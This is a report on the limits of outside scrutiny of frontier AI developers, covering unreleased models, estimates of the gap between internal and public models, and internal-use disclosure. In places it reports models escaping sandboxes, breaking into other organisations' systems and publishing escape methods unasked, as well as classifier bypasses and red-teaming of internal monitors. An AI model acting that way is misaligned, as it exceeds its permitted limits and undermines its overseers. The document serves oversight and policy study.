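# What outside scrutiny of frontier AI development cannot see

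## Who examines AI companies from outside, and what they cannot reach

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies sell access to some of their models, keep others for their own staff, and publish documents about some of their work. Outside scrutiny means examination by people the company does not employ or direct, such as journalists, independent researchers, evaluators, legislators and regulators. For the newest models, these outsiders depend heavily on what the company releases, announces or accidentally reveals.

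The fullest published source is usually the system card, in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards. Some cards are more than 200 pages long and contain frank admissions. But the company's own staff write the card and run most of the tests in it, and the company normally publishes it when it releases the model. By then, the model may already have been in use for weeks or months.

That earlier period matters for safety. The nonprofit evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that thieves can steal a powerful model before its release, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended while staff are using it or even during training. A test just before release comes too late for these risks, though it makes sense for cars or toys, where the danger falls mainly on the customer. METR added that when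 companies develop models in secret, the public is exposed to the danger without knowing about it.

### One model from training to release

The early development of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is unusually well documented. Most of the account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026). During training, Anthropic's staff took "snapshots", copies of the model at successive stages, and also worked with a version that had no safeguards. Early signs suggested a large jump in ability. With previous models, employees could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training showed that it was ready. This time Anthropic added a 24-hour review first.

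For that day, only a small testing group could use the model, and the company kept it out of agentic tools, in which a model works on a computer by itself. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had limits. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored everyday use.

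The public first heard of the model 30 days after that, by accident. Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) that a draft blog post about Mythos was in a publicly searchable data store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The publishing software made uploads public by default. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the material. When Fortune asked, Anthropic closed the store and confirmed that it was testing the model, which a small group of early-access customers already had.

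The system card came out on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. That day, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and only for defensive cybersecurity. Outside testers, including government organisations, already had access, and METR and the research group Epoch AI had tested the model before the release.

Ordinary customers had to wait until 9 June, and then they got a different model of the same class. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5, the version for general use, passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios explained in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A researcher who buys access to Fable 5 and asks it about hacking may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8, so a release does not necessarily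 give outsiders access to the capabilities that worried the company.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a comparable gate, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. The legal study *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model only internally for its whole lifetime. Outsiders may also know about a model long before they can use it. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* described an OpenAI model with gold-medal ability in competition mathematics that would not be publicly available for months.

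A company's use of its own models is usually called internal deployment, but writers disagree about what the term covers. Several reserve it for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also on sale. They define it by the task the model does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Here the term covers any use of a model by its developer for the developer's own work, whether or not the public can also use the model. Under the narrow definition, Mythos Preview would have stopped being internally deployed once the first customer had access, although Anthropic continued to use it internally as before.

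### The observers

Journalists work from company statements, documents and sources. Confronting a company with their findings is often enough to get a confirmation, as it was with Mythos. They can rarely test anything themselves. Fortune, for example, asked Pauwels to assess the files it was writing about. Their larger difficulty is knowing what to ask about.

Leakers are current or former insiders who pass on what they have seen. No other observer starts from inside the company, but each of them knows only what the job revealed. A company can shrink that further through compartmentalisation, which means limiting each employee's knowledge to what the work requires. METR's essay called for much stronger whistleblower protections, so that the public could be surer that companies follow their own safety policies. (The Mythos files needed no leaker. Somebody had left a setting unchanged.)

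Independent researchers can normally use whatever a customer can use and read whatever the company publishes. This is enough to make real discoveries about how models behave. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user seems to be, giving more cautious answers to people who seem to work at AI companies. Krywko describes the effect as small on average and harder to spot in newer models in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Customer access does not include models the company has not yet released, or the logs of what its staff do with them.

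Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, get more access because they test models before release under an agreement with the developer. Occasionally the company also gives them access to internal data or staff, which makes the examination a high-access assessment. Usually they get much less. Testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they sometimes get days where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said this happens because access is voluntary, so "you have to stay on their good side".

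Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview shows how a lack of time limits the evidence from outside testing. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. It found four, while its predecessor had found two. The testers had so little time that Anthropic presents the results as a lower bound, with no estimate of how much more the model could do. The time limit was also one of the reasons the model missed the remaining insight.

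Government institutes do related work with public authority behind them. The most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that independent evaluators can test companies' safety claims and so remove real or perceived conflicts of interest. The institutes sometimes see things that no customer sees. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Government testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Here too, the companies had agreed to the access.

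Only legislators and regulators, among outside observers, can compel companies to answer, and so far they have asked for summaries. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development of other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither text specifies what information about internal deployment a company should disclose or make public. US federal requirements are lighter still. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by their AI.

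### Three things that "nobody knows" can mean

Claims that outsiders do not know something about an AI company run together three different situations.

Some facts are known only inside the company. Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview internally, nearly all with earlier versions. During one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The public learned this from the system card, after the company had dealt with it. Anyone outside who had found one of those pages earlier would have had little chance of understanding what it was. Only past examples of this kind can be given, because nobody outside knows of any current ones.

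In other cases the company makes a public claim that nobody outside can check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said that the final version of its safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber "jailbreak", meaning a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Its evidence came from red-teaming campaigns, or simulated attacks, that OpenAI itself had organised. AISI could not properly test that final version. The claim may well have been true, but Transformer concluded in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that people had only OpenAI's word for it.

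Finally, some outsiders may know a fact but be unable to publish it. Anthropic found that its models' measured capabilities had begun to rise faster before Mythos Preview, at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where one places the break in the trend. It concluded that the gains came from human research and not, as one might worry, from AI accelerating its own development. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved, which it described as the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details would reveal sensitive research. External reviewers received more detail and could weigh the explanation, but they presumably could not share that detail with the public, which had only the conclusion.

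Each situation calls for a different remedy. If nobody outside the company has the fact, somebody must leak it or a law must require the company to report it. If outsiders want to check a public claim, they need access to the model or the records. If reviewers have already seen the evidence, more access achieves little, and they need the freedom to publish instead. Keeping these situations separate also helps readers avoid bad inferences. An evaluator may be silent because of a contract, and a claim that nobody can test may still be true.

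### Why better investigators would not be enough

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 piece in *Science* by the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz, argues from these incidents that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz gives the companies credit for reporting the incidents, and argues that without their reports outsiders had no way to "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had happened.

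Outsiders can sometimes discover such an incident themselves. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected the attack on its own systems and announced it days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. A victim can notice a break-in without necessarily knowing who was behind it. To reproduce one, outsiders need the unreleased model and the test environment, both of which the company has. They also need the company's logs to verify its account.

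The limits are structural because even a skilled and persistent investigator works with material that the company has selected. The company decides what becomes public, including which claims it makes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised statements about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The company also decides who gets access and on what terms, so evaluators depend on the goodwill of the firms they evaluate. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, note that the tests themselves come out of the same competitive environment as the models. The company also controls when information is released, though Mythos Preview's developer lost that control for about twelve days, between the Fortune story and the planned announcement.

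Companies may withhold information in good faith. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about computing resources could reveal a research strategy to competitors, and that details about safeguards could help people get round them. METR grants that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. But when a company keeps such information confidential, outsiders are in much the same position whether it is honest or dishonest, at least until something goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by contributors from more than twenty institutions, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

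On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their reports, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Krywko's article quotes two sceptics of the proposal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a right to redact defeats the purpose. He also warns that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The proposal would still be a real gain, because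 some outsiders would see a good deal of evidence that none can see now, but the company would decide what counts as proprietary.

Five areas are especially hard for outsiders to examine. They cannot independently measure the capabilities of an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. They also cannot observe a company's internal use of AI, including which tasks employees give it and how closely anyone supervises the work. Confidential evaluations rely on evidence that readers have not seen. The best evidence about a security incident, whether a break-in or the company's own AI acting outside its limits, is often in the company's logs. In government work, the customer may have its own reasons for secrecy in addition to the company's.

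## Estimating how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

Outsiders cannot test a model that only its developer can use, but they can often work out a minimum for its capability and age. They want to know the public–internal gap, which is the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers the public. They can measure this gap in time (how long the company has had a model as good as today's best public one) or in capability (how much better its best internal model is now). The two measures can move in opposite directions, so anyone who claims the gap is growing should specify which one they mean.

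### Results announced from unreleased models

The OpenAI model that AI Frontiers described reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. It was still unreleased when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so the company already had a model that was better at mathematics than its newest public one. A launch therefore does not necessarily close the gap between public and unreleased models.

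In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In November 2026, an unreleased model also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open question about prime numbers.

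Mathematics gives outsiders better evidence than most fields do. Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that found it, whereas most other claims about an unreleased model rest on the company's word. Each proof therefore shows that a capability existed by a known date, though it may have existed earlier, since the company chooses when to announce results.

It is much harder to tell how general the capability was. Readers of a proof cannot see how many attempts the model made, how many other problems it failed on, or what the computing cost. A model that succeeds once in a thousand expensive attempts can produce the same proof as one that succeeds every time. The olympiad result is a little more informative about reliability, because OpenAI did not choose the problems. But strength in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in hacking or biology, where the safety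 concerns are more direct.

Outsiders also cannot infer from an announcement what else a company has. AI Frontiers notes that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many were probably minor variants or old versions, but outsiders would have struggled to guess that number from xAI's product list. Google had an internal-only coding assistant trained on its proprietary data. Companies also have an obvious reason to announce a proof of a famous theorem, but good reasons to keep quiet about a new way of breaking into computers. Outsiders can therefore raise their estimates of what exists when a company announces something, but shouldn't lower them much when it doesn't.

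Estimating a time lag from a result also requires the date when ordinary customers could first do the same thing. For the olympiad model, that date was still months away in August 2025. For a famous open problem, there may never be a clear date, because later models can learn the proof in training once it is public.

### Dates in documents published later

A company that eventually releases a model often says when its staff started using it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement. The system card's dates for these events, 24 February and 7 April, are six weeks apart, and a small testing group had the model before 24 February.

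Those six weeks measure how long Anthropic took to announce the model. Ordinary customers got nothing of the same class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days (15 weeks) after wider internal use began. Six weeks therefore understates the gap between internal and public access by more than half.

Even 9 June was not a firm end point, because three days later Anthropic shut down access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration put export controls on them. Techdirt reported that the government acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told it about a jailbreak. A withdrawal like this immediately widens the gap between public and internal models, without any technical progress.

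Outsiders can sometimes combine documents to date a model that a company has not described. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' performance in the first stage of training. The forum writer gw guessed from the chart's labels, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same base, had produced one of the company's announced mathematical results. If so, the time between the result and Astra's release would give a rough lag for that family of models. However, two models built on the same base can differ greatly in ability.

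Dates from system cards are also biased. A company usually writes a system card for a model it is releasing, so the record contains few unreleased models and its averages leave out the longest lags. Some of the missing models may matter a great deal. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies think some models may be too dangerous to release.

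### A scale for capability

Outsiders need scores, not just dates, to estimate how much better an unreleased model is than public ones. The best public source of scores for unreleased models is a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The chart includes public models and internal snapshots, which METR scored on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

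Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one number, using a method from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough. It can also place old models that fail a hard benchmark completely on the same scale as new models that get everything right on an easy one.

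The AECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and judging the size of a difference requires a known one for comparison. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures that Anthropic published in December, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140 and OpenAI's o3 149. A gap of five points is therefore half the difference between the two Claude models, which Anthropic released eight months apart, in June 2024 and February 2025.

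Converting points into months requires a growth rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread that replots METR's chart in several ways, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, or about 2.4 a month. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would put the earlier rate at about 15 points a year. As a rough check, the two Claude Sonnet models show a gain of ten points in eight months, which is also 15 a year.

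The estimate of 1.9 is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This drop could mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

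The acceleration also appears in Epoch's ordinary index, which does not use Anthropic's private data. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist found that the slope for Anthropic's models on that index roughly doubled in late 2025, and that the trend was roughly straight before and after. That supports using a single recent rate for 2026. dprkay is less sure, and suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

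### From five points to months

In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between the scores of the best internal and best public models from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points. Counting the period when Fable was unavailable raises the average to 5.4, and a different assumption lowers it to 4.5.

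Dividing the gap in points by the monthly growth rate gives the lag in months. At 29 points a year, or about 2.42 a month, a five-point gap is a lag of about 2.1 months. The table gives the lag under other assumptions, using 15.3 points a year as the old rate and multiplying it by METR's estimates.

| Assumed growth | Gap of 4.5 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3 points a year (the old rate) | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
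| 21.4 a year (1.4 times) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 29 a year (1.9 times) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 42.7 a year (2.8 times) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The growth rate affects the estimate much more than Brinton's adjustments do. Raising the gap from 4.5 to 5.4 points changes the estimate by less than a month in every row, while going from the slowest growth rate to the fastest cuts it by almost two thirds. The top row is mainly a stress test, since the whole period falls after the acceleration began. About two months is a reasonable central estimate, and anything from six weeks to three months fits the evidence.

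The gap also varies around its average. It shrinks when the company releases a model and grows again as the staff get better ones. dprkay noticed that two internal snapshots in METR's chart have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart from them, which is about three weeks of progress. At the other extreme, 105 days passed between Mythos Preview's internal rollout and the release of Fable 5. That wait makes up about half of the period Brinton averaged over, so the 5-point figure depends heavily on one unusual model. The average could easily be smaller in a year with no comparable jump.

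Other features of the data suggest the real gap was larger. METR's chart dates an internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which leaves out any time when only a few had it. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so the chart may omit stronger ones. Because Fable 5 routes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, the public's gap in hacking, biology and chemistry was probably wider than the gap on the general index.

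These estimates are probably imprecise. dprkay warns that the error bars are very large and that the apparent patterns may be noise. The index may also tend to produce straight lines, since people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train models with the benchmarks in mind. A gap of 1.6 points on one day could be mostly measurement error. Averaging over seven months reduces random error, but not a bias that affects every internal score.

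### The figures from December 2026

Anthropic has since published newer scores itself, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by its chief science officer that came out on 4 December. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the post's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) gives the score of one internal model as 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. The 6.9-point difference is about the same as the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

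At 29 points a year, a gap of 6.9 points equals 2.9 months. ptd, a commenter replying to Lifland, rounds the gap to 7 points and the growth to 2 points a month, and gets 3.5 months. Both estimates are above Brinton's average, but they use a reading from a single day, which is a poor guide to a trend. Fable 5.2 was about a month old by then, and the gap would have been smaller on the day it came out.

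ptd also says that the November model scored 4.5 points more than Anthropic's best internal model in September. This allows an estimate that needs no growth rate. If the September model scored about 181.8, it was already better than the best model the public could use on 4 December, so the lag was more than two months. The margin is thin, though. It is only 2.4 points, and scores from different Anthropic documents may not be on quite the same scale. ptd points out that the company's system card gives 177.12 for Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's sibling, which is 2.3 points below the figure for Fable 5.2 in the new post. Someone who subtracted the system card's number from 186.3 would get a gap of 9.2 points, a third too large if the two siblings are really equal.

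Outsiders could also have made a fair guess without the internal scores. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, calculated that if Opus models had kept improving at the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the next one would have scored about 185 in mid-November. The internal model scored barely a point above that. Extrapolating from public releases will fail when a company makes an unexpected jump, but it gives outsiders a baseline, and they can ask a company that is far above it to explain the difference.

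There is less evidence for OpenAI. Its November chart includes an unreleased model from the same month, but it plots pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan explains that this measure does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. In oaoage's summary, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the AECI, a difference three times Brinton's average gap. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. The chart thus shows that OpenAI had an unreleased model in November, but not how capable it was. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their levels.

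Estimates based on computing power have a similar problem. A company can have vast data centres without hiding a vast model. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the computing used to train its models. 机器之心 quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

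### Whether the gap will widen

If capability grows at a steady rate, the gap in points between a company's unreleased and public models is that rate multiplied by the release lag. With a lag of three months and growth of 15 points a year, the gap is 3.75 points. If growth doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to 7.5 points. To keep the gap at 3.75 points, the company would have to halve the lag.

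This is the first step in an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Patel expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of building its successors, which would widen the gap in capability even if nothing else changed. Patel also thinks the lag itself will grow, because releasing a model will have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits for a leading company.

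Much of the burden of releasing a model is tedious work. The company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which its own researchers do not need. In a race, this takes time away from the next model. Releases also carry political risk. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish, and that if each new release then threatens another group of workers, companies may prefer to avoid the public anger and government intervention that releases would bring. Using the same model privately would attract much less attention. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to release models, because it would earn far more from superintelligence than from a few extra months of sales.

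AI Frontiers had made a related argument in August 2025, that a company has little reason to sell rivals a tool that would speed up their research as well as its own. Patel concludes that companies should have to release a model before using it to build the next one, but the forecast could be right even if that policy is a bad idea.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models, because their research is very expensive. From a graph that OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of usage were each using $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks it can afford only a few more doublings. To fund research at this scale, a company needs customers, or investors who believe it will have customers, and both judge it largely by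 the models they can see.

Competition also limits the gap, up to a point. If a company holds back its best model and a rival releases something better than the company's public models, customers can switch. But a company only has to match what its rivals offer. One that is six months ahead could keep its two best models to itself and still sell the best product on the market. Competition therefore limits the gap to roughly the size of the leader's lead, and Patel worries about a leader that has pulled away from the rest.

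Companies can sell a model to selected customers before releasing it to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview two months before ordinary customers had anything like it. A company could earn a good deal from a few large customers while the gap between its best model and its public ones stayed wide, so the need for revenue is a better reason to expect some release than to expect general release.

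The claim about tedious work is probably the weakest part of Patel's case. If AI speeds up research, it should also speed up building interfaces, testing safeguards and drafting documents, so preparing a release could take less time. Legal review, negotiations with partners and government approval are harder to speed up because they depend on people outside the company. The forecast of a longer lag is more convincing if these become the main causes of delay.

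The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether the gap is growing. Mythos Preview's wait was long, but on some dates in the chart, public and internal models were only weeks apart, and the larger gap in December came from one reading. A better test would be to record how many days pass after each new internal model before the public can use one with the same score, and to see whether that number rises over several generations. Outsiders could easily calculate this, but only Anthropic and METR have published scores for Anthropic's internal models, and Anthropic could stop supplying the data.

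## Establishing how unreleased models are used inside the company

Outsiders who know an unreleased model's test scores still do not know how its developer is using it. Staff might be asking it to check their own code, one question at a time, or letting it run experiments overnight and change the software that trains its successor. The second use carries far more risk, but outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

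### Why internal use goes unnoticed

When a company releases a model, many independent people begin to observe it, and they need only an ordinary account to do so. Customers try it on tasks the company never thought of and complain when it misbehaves. Researchers run their own tests and publish the results, and journalists write about both.

Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use generates no such signals. The only users are employees, who are normally bound by confidentiality and take complaints to a colleague or an internal reporting channel. The model's actions may leave detailed logs, but the company owns them. Some of the damage would also be hard to trace. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, write exploitable flaws into code, or poison the data that trains its successors.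 A flaw in training code looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and outsiders might first notice its effects in a later model, with no way to identify the cause.

Outsiders notice when a model's actions reach another organization's computers, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But they don't see failures confined to the company's own systems, so a year in which outsiders see no failures is weak evidence of how models behaved inside the company.

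A later release does not show outsiders how the company used the model internally, because the public version may be set up differently. Kwon and Casper write that public versions have refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions, while internal ones may have far fewer safeguards. Some internal models are "helpful-only", meaning the company designed them to comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to run code, launch training runs and edit experimental code. A researcher who tests the public version may not learn whether the internal one has any of these permissions.

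### What companies have disclosed since 2025

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the evaluator Apollo Research, was the first full statement of the problem. It describes three ways in which internal use differs from public use. The model may have different safeguards and permissions, people or other AI systems inside the company have privileged access to it, and the company can apply it to its most valuable work, above all AI research.

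Stix and colleagues worried most about that last use. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a company that can automate their work gets further ahead, and can then use its better model to automate more of it. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could gain access and resources through the research it is doing, or a small group of people could build up great power before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues recommended testing models for such scheming before internal use, setting tiers of staff access, and creating a board and a team to supervise internal use. They also recommended that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

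The case made in 2025 for regulating internal use rested on companies' incentives and on comparisons with fields such as pesticides and dangerous pathogens, where rules cover a product before anyone sells it. Its proponents acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies were using their best models with minimal scrutiny or plenty.

A forum post, *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, draws the stronger conclusion from public materials that outsiders should assume a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says it can. This inference is shaky, since a company may monitor carefully without saying so. The assumption is more useful for putting the burden of proof on companies, because a company with good monitoring can easily describe it in general terms. The post recommends that companies at least log all internal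 use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns.

Companies have disclosed a fair amount since then. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview described the 24-hour review and the incidents that followed. In 2026 OpenAI explained how it monitors its internal coding agents. Google published figures on how much of its code AI writes in the 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

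### A checklist for internal use

Charnock and colleagues turned the general worry into questions that a company could answer, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table shortens their list and adds two questions. One is about permissions and comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that companies list the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. The other is who has the authority to stop the model, which Charnock and colleagues leave out, although they do ask how a company plans to respond to worrying behaviour. "None cited" means that neither paper cites a public answer.

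| Heading | Question | Closest public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the internal model related to the public ones? | OpenAI calls its mini and nano models smaller, faster variants of its flagship; Anthropic calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two configurations of one model |
| Capabilities | How does it score on research tasks, and where is it far ahead of public models? | Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, and its December 2026 index scores |
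| Capabilities | What share of the computing for internal AI use goes to unreleased models? | None cited |
| Usage | On which tasks do staff use it? | OpenAI has said that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run; Anthropic has said only that staff used Mythos Preview widely |
| Usage | How long does it work without a human steering it? | Google's 88% figure, which gives no durations |
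| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | None cited |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards apply inside the company? | OpenAI's account of monitoring its coding agents |
| Safety mitigations | Has anyone tried to defeat them? | A METR researcher's test of part of Anthropic's monitoring |
| Safety mitigations | How does it score on tests for misalignment? | System cards, usually after internal use has begun |
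| Governance | Who may use it? | Anthropic's card describes a small testing group, then wider access |
| Governance | What may it do without approval, and what may staff never use it for? | None cited |
| Governance | Which behaviours does the company watch for, and what happens next? | OpenAI's description of its escalation process and the teams involved |
| Governance | Who can stop it? | Anthropic and OpenAI describe checks before internal use; neither paper cites a rule on who can halt it afterwards |

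The gaps are mostly about permissions, human review and computing, which largely determine how much harm a misbehaving model could do before somebody intervened. Companies can reasonably object to disclosing how they use computing, because rivals who saw a sudden shift towards internal use might speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish a rough summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

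A company's silence about human review of its training pipeline is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues list this review among four disclosures that they think would bring large benefits with little burden or risk. The other three are the behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how far internal models exceed public ones in relevant areas, and which safeguards are in place. An examiner who can get only a short meeting with a company should probably use it to ask about these four.

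The wording of the answers matters because "humans remain involved" could mean that an expert reads every line before it takes effect, or that somebody sets a goal in the morning and looks at the result in the evening. Google's 88% figure is informative, but it covers whether people guide the AI while it works, not whether they check the finished change, and it applies to code changes in general. An examiner should ask what share of changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews, what the reviewer does, and which months the figure covers.

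Answers also go out of date quickly. A company that reports only in system cards describes how AI helped build the model it is releasing, and may leave out other ongoing work. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

Even complete answers would come from the company, which Charnock and colleagues concede could understate the risks. They think it has only weak incentives to mislead, because written statements can embarrass it later. That seems too optimistic for internal use, where outsiders may never see anything that contradicts the statements. Testing gives better evidence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A questionnaire could not have found these, because the company can't list weaknesses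 it doesn't know about. Such tests are still unusual, though Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information about internal use for its Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### The claim that internal safeguards are missing

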